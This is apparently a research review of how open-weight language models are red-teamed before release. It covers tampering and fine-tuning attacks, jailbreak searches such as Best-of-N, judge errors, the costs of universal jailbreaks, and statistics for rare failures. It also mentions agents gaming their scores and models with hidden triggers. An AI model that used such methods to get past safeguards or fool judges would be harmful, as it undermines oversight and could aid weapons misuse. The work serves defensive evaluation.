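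The final cyber tests used five simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Without hints, every model scored 0%, including o3. This suggests that none of them could run a complex attack alone, but the scores don't show which model was better or how close any of them came to succeeding. Most failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. Ordinary progress in AI agents would fix such problems, so the result may not hold for long. By August 2026, Russinovich was describing newer open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, as approaching the strongest proprietary systems.

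Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated the danger. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps, such as the lack of examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and they didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack.

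The most important limit is that the rival open models received neither the malicious fine-tuning nor the same tools on most tests, so their scores understate what an attacker could get out of them. This probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which is the safer error when judging how much danger a release adds. But the results don't show how much of the lead over DeepSeek came from the model and how much from the extra training. For a clean comparison, a developer has to pay to fine-tune each rival model in the same way.

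### What the outside reviewers asked for

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement (METR, 2025). OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain, and did not ask METR to judge whether to publish the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted. METR counted eight, perhaps because it considered one of the urgent recommendations only partly adopted.

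Some of the changes affected the results directly. An earlier version of the test on errors in laboratory procedures had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again. Also at METR's urging, the researchers added the training data with deliberate errors. They specified the adversary's resources, published results for a copy with only its refusals removed, and showed for one evaluation how performance changed when the model used more computing power to answer. The results for that copy are particularly useful because they show how much of the final score came from compliance and how much from new skill.

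OpenAI did not give METR clear criteria for High. It replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, its reasoning for them or how it had registered them. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the tuned model had not reached High in either field. Outsiders can examine the scores behind that conclusion but can't check how far they were from the thresholds.

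### Searching over ways to tamper

OpenAI's researchers chose most of their training methods by judgement. An attack search can choose them instead if each attempt alters a copy of the model in a different way. The search varies the method, the training examples and settings such as how far each step may move the weights.

*TamperBench* (2026) ran searches of this kind on 21 open-weight models, most of them with 8 billion parameters (another word for weights) or fewer. For each of nine types of tampering, the program tried 40 combinations of settings per model, or about 7,500 trials in all. It looked for the altered weights θ′ that solve

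maximise H(θ′), subject to U(θ′) ≥ 0.9 × U(θ)

where θ stands for the original weights, H for a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and U for accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The harmfulness score rises when an answer to a harmful request is compliant, specific and convincing. The condition rejects any copy that has lost more than a tenth of its general ability. Without it, the search can reward damage. The most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, and such a model would probably be little use to a criminal.

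For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 while preserving the model's general ability. Combining fine-tuning with a jailbreak was the most effective method on 14 of them, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 against 0.84. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more compliant. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were no more resistant, scoring 0.88 and 0.93 in smaller searches.

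The search matters because a defence may work only at the settings its inventors tried. *TamperBench* reports an experiment with Booster, a training method meant to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning. When the researchers tuned Booster against a weakened attack, with few steps and little harmful data, the defended Qwen3-8B had a harmfulness score of 0.07 after that attack. Under the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of the defence on all three models tested. A developer that had run only the weaker attack could have reported that the safeguard worked almost perfectly.

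Inventors' own tests have overstated the durability of safeguards before. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and presented it as the first method to survive rigorous red teaming. Later that year, Qi and colleagues tested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the fine-tuning could defeat it. Casper and colleagues see the same pattern across the literature. Inventors often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best independent result Casper and colleagues know of is resistance to several hundred steps.

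A defence can also fail against a kind of attack it wasn't built for. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. Instead of fine-tuning the models, they used a simple edit that weakens refusals. It raised the attack's success rate against a SEAM-protected Llama model from 0% to 96% on one set of harmful requests. TAR did better on another set, where the success rate rose from 5% to 26%. These figures overstate the attack's success because they count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked. But when Kuo and colleagues chose a single variant using separate requests, it still succeeded 84% of the time against SEAM on the first set.

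A wider search takes more resources, and nobody yet knows which attacks a tester can safely leave out. Besides fine-tuning, an attacker can delete some weights, store them less precisely, merge the model with another, or train a new model on the original's answers. Casper and colleagues point out that any of these can weaken safety, but that researchers have rarely tried them against models with tamper-resistant training. They also warn that without common standards, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on whatever test they use.

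### Keeping the knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal dangerous knowledge it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents, which took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

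The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. It is still only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens used in the original training. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. For many attackers, finding the right text could be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, though the researchers note that the size of this obstacle is unclear.

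Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of knowledge. Casper and colleagues find it less effective against general tendencies such as toxicity, and they consider its effect on skills that attackers and defenders share, such as hacking, an open question. Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training text for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half, yet the model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and did not have the same cut. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins mainly harmed performance on tasks about viruses, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

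O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was supplied in the prompt, as it would be if the model had a search tool. Another safeguard, added after training, helped, but no defence they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. A release test would miss this weakness if the altered model had no access to a browser or a library of papers.

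Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering by also training the model to be bad at the unwanted subject, with medicine as a harmless stand-in. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, the model took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, which made it worse at predicting such text. They counted how many tokens of medical fine-tuning an attacker needed to make the model as good at medical text as one trained without any filter. The table gives this count in millions of tokens. It also includes RMU, the unlearning method that Che and colleagues also tested, applied here after filtered training.

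| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20, and this advantage grew with each increase in model size. But fine-tuning a model that small on 2.09 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of its training text, costs almost nothing. The advantage would have to keep growing through models hundreds of times larger before suppression could stop a determined attacker. Suppression also somewhat damaged the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

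*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) questioned whether counts like these measure resistance. Many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, and training moves faster from some of them than from others. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues changed the weights of the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* in a way that left its answers the same, then fine-tuned it on biology questions. The apparent benefit of filtering disappeared. After 293 steps, the changed model reached 69.3% accuracy on the questions it was training on, compared with 58.5% for the filtered model without the change and 68.9% for the unfiltered model.

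The results only partly support Rosati and colleagues' inference that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance. On questions the models had not trained on, the altered filtered model reached 54%, up from 45% but still short of the unfiltered model's 60%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the runs varied considerably. The attack was also much shorter than the longest ones in *Deep Ignorance*, and it used a basic training algorithm, so the effect could differ with the more elaborate algorithms that attackers often choose.

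The reverse experiment is more worrying for a release test. The researchers changed the unfiltered model's weights, again without affecting its answers, and slowed its learning so much that it ended at 43% on the new questions, below the ordinary filtered model. A developer could use the same method to make a dangerous model look resistant, and an attacker who knew about it could reverse it with almost no effort. Testers who report how many steps a safeguard survived should therefore let the search make such changes to the weights before it starts training. The step counts in *DETER* need the same check.

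### Making the stripped model unreliable

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich, at Microsoft, proposes a defence that lets attackers edit out a model's refusals. The edited model then answers dangerous requests fluently but often gets something essential wrong. To train this behaviour, the developer repeatedly simulates the removal of refusals and rewards plausible but faulty answers in that state. Separate training keeps the unmodified model refusing as before and its other behaviour much the same.

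The method met its preset targets on seven of eight models. After refusal removal, a judge model found fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of those seven models' answers to chemical and biological requests not seen in training. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models without the defence. This comparison is essential because some undefended models were already unreliable, such as gpt-oss-20b, which made a fatal error in 45% of its answers.

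An attacker can partly get around the defence by asking the same question many times. Russinovich drew 64 answers to each request and combined the details that came up most often. This produced a fully usable procedure for 8% of requests on Qwen3-14B and 63% on Qwen3.5-27B, though he tested only 24 requests per model. The defence also doesn't protect against jailbreaks that leave the weights unchanged or attackers who fine-tune the model on correct information from elsewhere, and it fails if a clean copy of the model is already public. A wrong answer about a hazardous chemical may also be dangerous, and Russinovich acknowledges that safe use would need closer supervision of the false content than he has shown.

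Testers could easily misjudge a defence like this. If they counted compliant answers, they would record it as a complete failure, and if they checked the accuracy of only one answer per request, they would miss what an attacker could piece together from 64 answers.

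## What counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed, as in Cisco's tests. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published rates are usually the share of harmful requests that the attack got the model to answer, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow per request.

Suppose testers make k attempts at each of n requests. Let J(i, j) be 1 if the judge counts attempt j at request i as a success, and 0 otherwise. The two rates are:

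Share of attempts = (1 / nk) × Σᵢ Σⱼ J(i, j)

Share of requests = (1 / n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ J(i, j)

The maximum score across k attempts at a request is 1 if any attempt worked, so the share of requests counted as successful attacks cannot fall as testers make more attempts per request.

Suppose testers send two models the same 100 requests, repeating each request 50 times. Model A always answers 20 of the requests and never answers the other 80, while Model B answers each request one time in five. Both models answer on 20% of attempts, but someone who keeps trying gets answers to 20 requests from A and almost certainly to all 100 from B.

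If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. In a comparison reported in 2023, Huang and colleagues drew 392 responses per request for their own jailbreak, which varies how randomly a model chooses its words, but only one for the token-swapping attack of Zou and colleagues. They reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and the other attack on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two medical treatments by measuring survival after two years for one and three years for the other.

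Researchers sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, repeating each one 50 times with the model's word choice set to be highly random. The judge recorded at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the gap isn't exact, but a new jailbreak should have to beat simple repetition before anyone calls it effective.

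A tester can avoid much of this confusion by stating the unit. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results for new models, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons requests in November 2026, this was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If every request had the same odds and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 95% against Gemini and 51% against GPT.

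### The choice of requests

Another problem with the 83% figure is that many of the 160 requests were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate the policy in one case, might in seven, and clearly would not in two. A model that answers harmless requests is behaving properly, but each answer raises its attack success rate.

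Writing better requests takes considerable work. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 360 requests that FAR.AI prepared, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half state a plainly harmful aim. The other half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, whatever reason the person gives. Two specialists rated each technical request on whether it made scientific sense, how much harm it could do, and whether someone could reword it to sound innocent without changing its content. The specialists agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with ordinary industrial ones. This matters for a release test because a developer could lower its model's score by choosing milder or vaguer requests in those fields.

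### How a judge's errors change the rate

Even with good requests, the reported rate depends on how often the judge is wrong. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

R = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

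Take 10,000 attempts, of which 0.5% truly succeed. The judge catches 90% of the real successes and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Judge reports success | Judge reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Real failures | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The judge labels 244 responses as successes, nearly five times the true number, and only 45 of them are real. It mislabels only a small share of responses, but failed attempts are so common that the ones it labels as successes outnumber all the real successes. If half the attempts had succeeded, the same judge would have reported a success rate of 46%, slightly below the true rate.

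Testers who know the judge's error rates can solve the formula for α, but when successes are rare, a small error in those rates can change the answer greatly. If the judge's false positive rate were 2.4% instead of 2%, the same 244 flagged responses would imply about five real successes instead of 50. Having people read all 244 is safer, but they would still not find the five successes that the judge missed among the other 9,756 responses.

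FAR.AI's judge has a similar false positive rate but misses more successful attacks. It uses GPT-5.4-mini to score how fully a reply complies, how relevant it is, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it covers, and the reply has to pass all three. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies. Compared with their final labels, the judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. This is a reasonable trade-off for a leaderboard, since it makes the reported successes more credible. In a release test, a missed success is worse than a false alarm because it can lead to the publication of a dangerous model, while a false alarm takes some reading time if people check it.

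The same judge can also make different errors on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two models have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It reports 46% for the first model, where most of its errors are missed successes, and 60% for the second, where most are failures counted as successes. They also cite a study in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A simple rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report a judge's error rates separately for each model and each kind of attack.

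### Searches that exploit the judge

An attack search increases false positives in two ways. First, it makes many attempts, which gives the judge many chances to be wrong. If the model never helps but the judge flags 2% of its replies at random, 100 attempts at a request will produce at least one false success 87% of the time. Second, the search keeps whatever scores well, including replies that merely look harmful. If this selection raised the false positive rate in the example from 2% to 10% without producing more real successes, the judge would report 1,040 successes, of which only 45 would be real.

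*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judge models with people's ratings of more than 6,000 responses, drawn from five attacks on four open-weight models. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request up to 10,000 times and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. Across several attacks, people rated responses from late in a search as no more harmful than early ones.

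On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. This result makes the judges look worse than they are in general, because people rated only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. That left out the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But flagged responses determine whether a model fails a release test, so poor accuracy on them is still a serious problem.

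Adding more judges may not solve it, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Judges can also be attacked directly. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that adding optimised text could substantially raise the scores judge models gave, and that a judge's resistance depended heavily on its instructions and underlying model.

A safety team can score the final results with a separate judge that was not used in the search. Held-out tasks played a similar role in *Claudini*, where they exposed agents that had gamed their scores. The team can also collect several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* found more reliable. People should then read the responses that the decision depends on.

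### Compliance, correctness and real help

Most attack success rates measure only compliance, which means that the model tries to answer a harmful request. The answer may be wrong, or it may add nothing to what the person could find in a library. Release decisions are ultimately about uplift, the increase in someone's real ability to do harm. Raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for instance, could mark instructions as harmful even if the instructions would fail in practice. FAR.AI's labellers required enough specific detail for an expert to check, but neither they nor the automated judge checked whether the detail was right.

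Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, perhaps because the model has to work through a disguised request or play a part. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures the loss as a share of the model's original accuracy:

Jailbreak tax = (accuracy without refusals − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without refusals

The jailbreak tax is the proportion of a model's accuracy that is lost when it is jailbroken. To measure it, researchers made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, and then jailbroke them. If a model without refusals gets 80% of questions right and the jailbroken model gets 60% of its answers right, the tax is 25%. The calculation includes only cases in which the jailbreak got an answer.

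Developers can't count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five biology benchmarks and found that the loss of capability shrank as models improved. Claude Opus 4.6 lost very little under nearly all of the jailbreaks when it was allowed to reason at length. Larger losses tended to remain on tasks that need a lot of reasoning and, apparently, when the model worked as an agent. Most of the jailbreaks did not get past Anthropic's current filters, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without those filters.

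*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found the same in an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request made directly, but three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, which took about 15 minutes to reuse and needed no changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

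Multiple-choice benchmarks can show whether a model has kept its knowledge, but it takes a specialist to judge whether a long procedure would work and which missing step would stop a novice. Reliability matters too. If a jailbroken model produces ten plans and only an expert can pick out the one that works, it helps a beginner much less than a model that gets the plan right every time.

Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks combines scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can discover it. The result runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0, however well it works. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks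 across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a similar rating system.

Anthropic's example of this comparison is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else could would have been serious. Today the same output would score 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. The severity of a finding can fall while a developer is still deciding whether to publish, so testers should record which tools they used for comparison and when.

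### Universal jailbreaks and what they cost

Even when every success is real, the success rate doesn't measure how much work an attacker would have to do. Suppose testers get one model to comply with all 100 harmful requests but need a different jailbreak for each, while a single jailbreak gets another model to comply with 80 of them. The second model is easier to misuse despite its lower success rate, because one person can post the jailbreak and others can copy it.

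FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one field, such as cyber threats. In July 2026 it tested four closed models with 1,000 random combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques, plus 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer. It first tried each combination on eight requests per field. It tried those that worked on at least half on 24 new requests, then tested those that passed on the full set of 72.

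The leaderboard ranks models by the cost of finding one universal jailbreak:

Cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before success

Suppose each attempt costs two cents. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and makes 95 more attempts with the one in ten that does well, which averages 17.5 attempts, or 35 cents, per candidate. If one candidate in 50 is universal, finding it costs about $17.50. FAR.AI's fuller calculation gives a higher cost when the successful jailbreaks are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find than ten different tricks.

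| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choice | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok in the cyber domain alone at $24, while the technical report estimates $206 for an attacker who screens candidates and then confirms the best. The lower figure appears to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The order of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind the higher estimate. All the figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Those over $14,000 are statistical lower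 limits for models on which the search found no jailbreaks.

FAR.AI found no universal biological jailbreak in any of the four models, but its judge missed a third of the real biological successes in the hand-labelled sample. If it missed a third for every jailbreak, even one that worked on every request would score only 67%, below the threshold. The miss rate must have varied between jailbreaks, because the expert's combinations had included ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Even so, the misses may have kept other universal jailbreaks from being counted.

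The leaderboard is also weak evidence of how these models would do if their weights were published and the hosted services' filters were gone. When FAR.AI sent its requests to Claude Fable 5 without any jailbreak, Anthropic's service blocked every one before the model began to reply. The tests also did not include searches that adapt to the target's replies.

An attacker who has downloaded the weights pays for computing rather than for each query. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the computing operations each attack needs, and finds that the number can differ by a factor of up to about five between types of harm within one model. Gradient-based attacks needed much more computation on larger models, but model size gave little protection against ready-made prompts, which need little computation. A release test should therefore report the least computation needed for a successful attack for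 each type of harm, including attacks by tampering, which may need far less than finding a jailbreak.

### Scoring the request and the reply separately

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale, a company that sells red teaming, grades these cases. Graders first score how harmful the request is without seeing the reply, because a dangerous reply makes an innocent question look malicious. They then score uplift by asking what the user would still have to supply. A user who gets working code only has to find a target, while one who gets an explanation must also write the code.

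The two scores together give a severity of critical, high or medium. A working attack scanner produced by the model is a medium finding if the user asked for help checking their own code, but a critical one if the user named a victim. Graders score whole conversations, so three harmless-looking answers that together make a working tool count as providing the tool. Oathout and colleagues also recommend testing models as coding agents and having cyber experts judge what the agents build.

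In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models. A judge model counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. These percentages count critical and medium findings together. Each prompt was a single message, so an adaptive search would probably have succeeded more often. The results still show how much an attacker could get from an open-weight model without running a search or changing its weights.

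Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Its testers write about the same topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious only as the risk rises. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also combines measures of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Without the second measure, a model that refused every question about network security would get a perfect score despite being useless to the people who protect networks.

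Over-refusal can be deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around Claude Fable 5, in which its filters block some harmless cyber requests to be surer of catching dangerous ones. Anthropic can narrow that margin later. If a developer trains the same caution into published weights, honest users who run the model unmodified will keep getting the refusals, while attackers can remove them.

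## How much searching is enough and what a pass shows

One confirmed attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed search shows only that a particular attacker with a particular budget found none. If a safety team spends $20,000 on an attack search and finds nothing, it cannot tell from that result whether the model is sound or the search needed another $5,000 or a different method.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading a failed attack can be. The researchers adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the defences, the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. For two defences that rearrange or mark the prompt, the success rate rose from about 1% with a fixed set of attacks to more than 95% with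 the adapted search. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so careless grading doesn't explain the difference. They conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, and that the most a tester can do is try hard to break it and fail.

*Security practices in AI development* (2025) makes the same point by analogy with software, where testing can't cover everything a program might do. Repeated rounds of red teaming and retraining don't remove the problem. A clean result can still be useful evidence, depending on how thorough the search was.

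### What a run of failures shows

Suppose every try has the same probability p of success and the tries are independent. The chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 3,000 tries without a success, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1%.

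An attacker who tries 1,000 times at a 0.1% success rate has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that 1,000 tries would have no more than a 5% chance of producing a success, the tester needs about 58,000 tries with no successes. At these thresholds, the tester has to make about 58 times as many tries as the attacker, which is hard when the attacker has a private copy of the model.

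The tries also have to differ. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending that prompt 3,000 times amounts to one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of tries. A result near 1 means the tries were different.

Pooling the results can hide a dangerous request. If the 3,000 tries consist of 30 at each of 100 requests, the 0.1% limit applies to the average across requests, while the limit for any single request is about 10%. The model could give usable help with one request on every tenth try, and the test would still have about a 4% chance of recording no successes. If the judge misses a quarter of successes, the limit on the average rises to about 0.13%.

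### Attackers who choose their prompts

The 3/n limit applies only to prompts drawn at random from the same source as the tester's, so it doesn't limit how often an attacker who looks for prompts that work will succeed. Suppose one prompt in ten million from that source always gets a dangerous answer. A tester who draws 3,000 at random has a 0.03% chance of finding it. An attacker might find it by revising prompts that almost work, or read it on a forum, and would then succeed every time.

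Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to disguise them. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who sent only the original wording, even 100,000 times, would probably have seen no harmful answer.

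An adaptive search helps when failed attempts contain clues about a weakness, but sometimes they contain none. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses models that misbehave only in a rare context, such as when a hidden trigger is present. Until a query includes the trigger, the model answers as a safe model would, so the search has nothing to adapt to. If the number of queries multiplied by the trigger's frequency is around one or less, no black-box method can reliably tell the two models apart. White-box probing can get round this limit, and a developer has the weights of its own model, so it has little excuse for relying on black-box tests alone.

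A search's success rate doesn't predict how often ordinary users will encounter a failure either. *CART* (2026), which presents an adaptive red-teaming system, warns that its results describe what the system found and do not estimate failure rates in real use. This limitation matters less for a release test, because the people the test is meant to stop will also be searching for failures.

### How success grows with repeated tries

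Repeating a request, which often worked on Llama 2, also works on some newer models. Angell and colleagues sent five models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
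| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge scored the answers, so false positives may account for some of the increase. But Olmo's low figure suggests they were rare, at least for that model.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested the Best-of-N attack, which also varies the request at random, on 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them when asked once in plain wording, with 41% after up to 100 variations each, and with 78% after up to 10,000. Running 100 variations of every request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded for half of the requests. People reviewed every answer that the automated judge flagged, but they counted any relevant information as a success, even if it was incomplete.

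Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law in the number of tries N:

−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b depend on the model and the attack. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the formula gives a straight line, which a tester can extend to larger numbers of tries. The line through Claude's results at 100 and 10,000 tries, for example, gives about 62% at 1,000. When the researchers used the first 1,000 tries on text models to predict the success rate at 10,000, they were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models, which is the more dangerous error for a release test.

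The growth slows because requests differ in difficulty. The easy ones succeed within a few tries, and further gains have to come from requests with a very small chance per try. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe these chances with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. From n tries per request, they predict the result of N tries as

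ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n / N)^α

where a larger α means that success grows faster. If 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.3, the formula predicts 70% after 1,000. Predictions of this kind, from 100 tries to 1,000, missed by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

The value of α applies only to the attacker, model, judge and requests that produced it. For example, of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one did better with a single try, but the other had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer that compares attacks on their first try may therefore choose the one that is weaker over repeated tries for its release test.

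Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In his model, the exponent slowly increases with the number of tries, so a straight line fitted to a small test will eventually underestimate the attacker. This fits the errors Hughes and colleagues saw. Biroli's model has five parameters and predicted results at 10,000 tries from no more than 100 variations per request, though each variation needed many sampled answers. He tested it on five AI models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. His model doesn't cover attacks that use the results of earlier attempts, such as token swapping or PAIR.

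These curves help little when every try has failed, because a tester needs some successes to estimate how fast success grows. Without any, the tester can conclude little more than the 3/n rule allows.

### Forecasting rare failures

A tester can learn more from a failed prompt by estimating how close it came to working. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

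The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the extreme scores follow a straight line:

log(1 / n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then use them to calculate ψ for a larger n.

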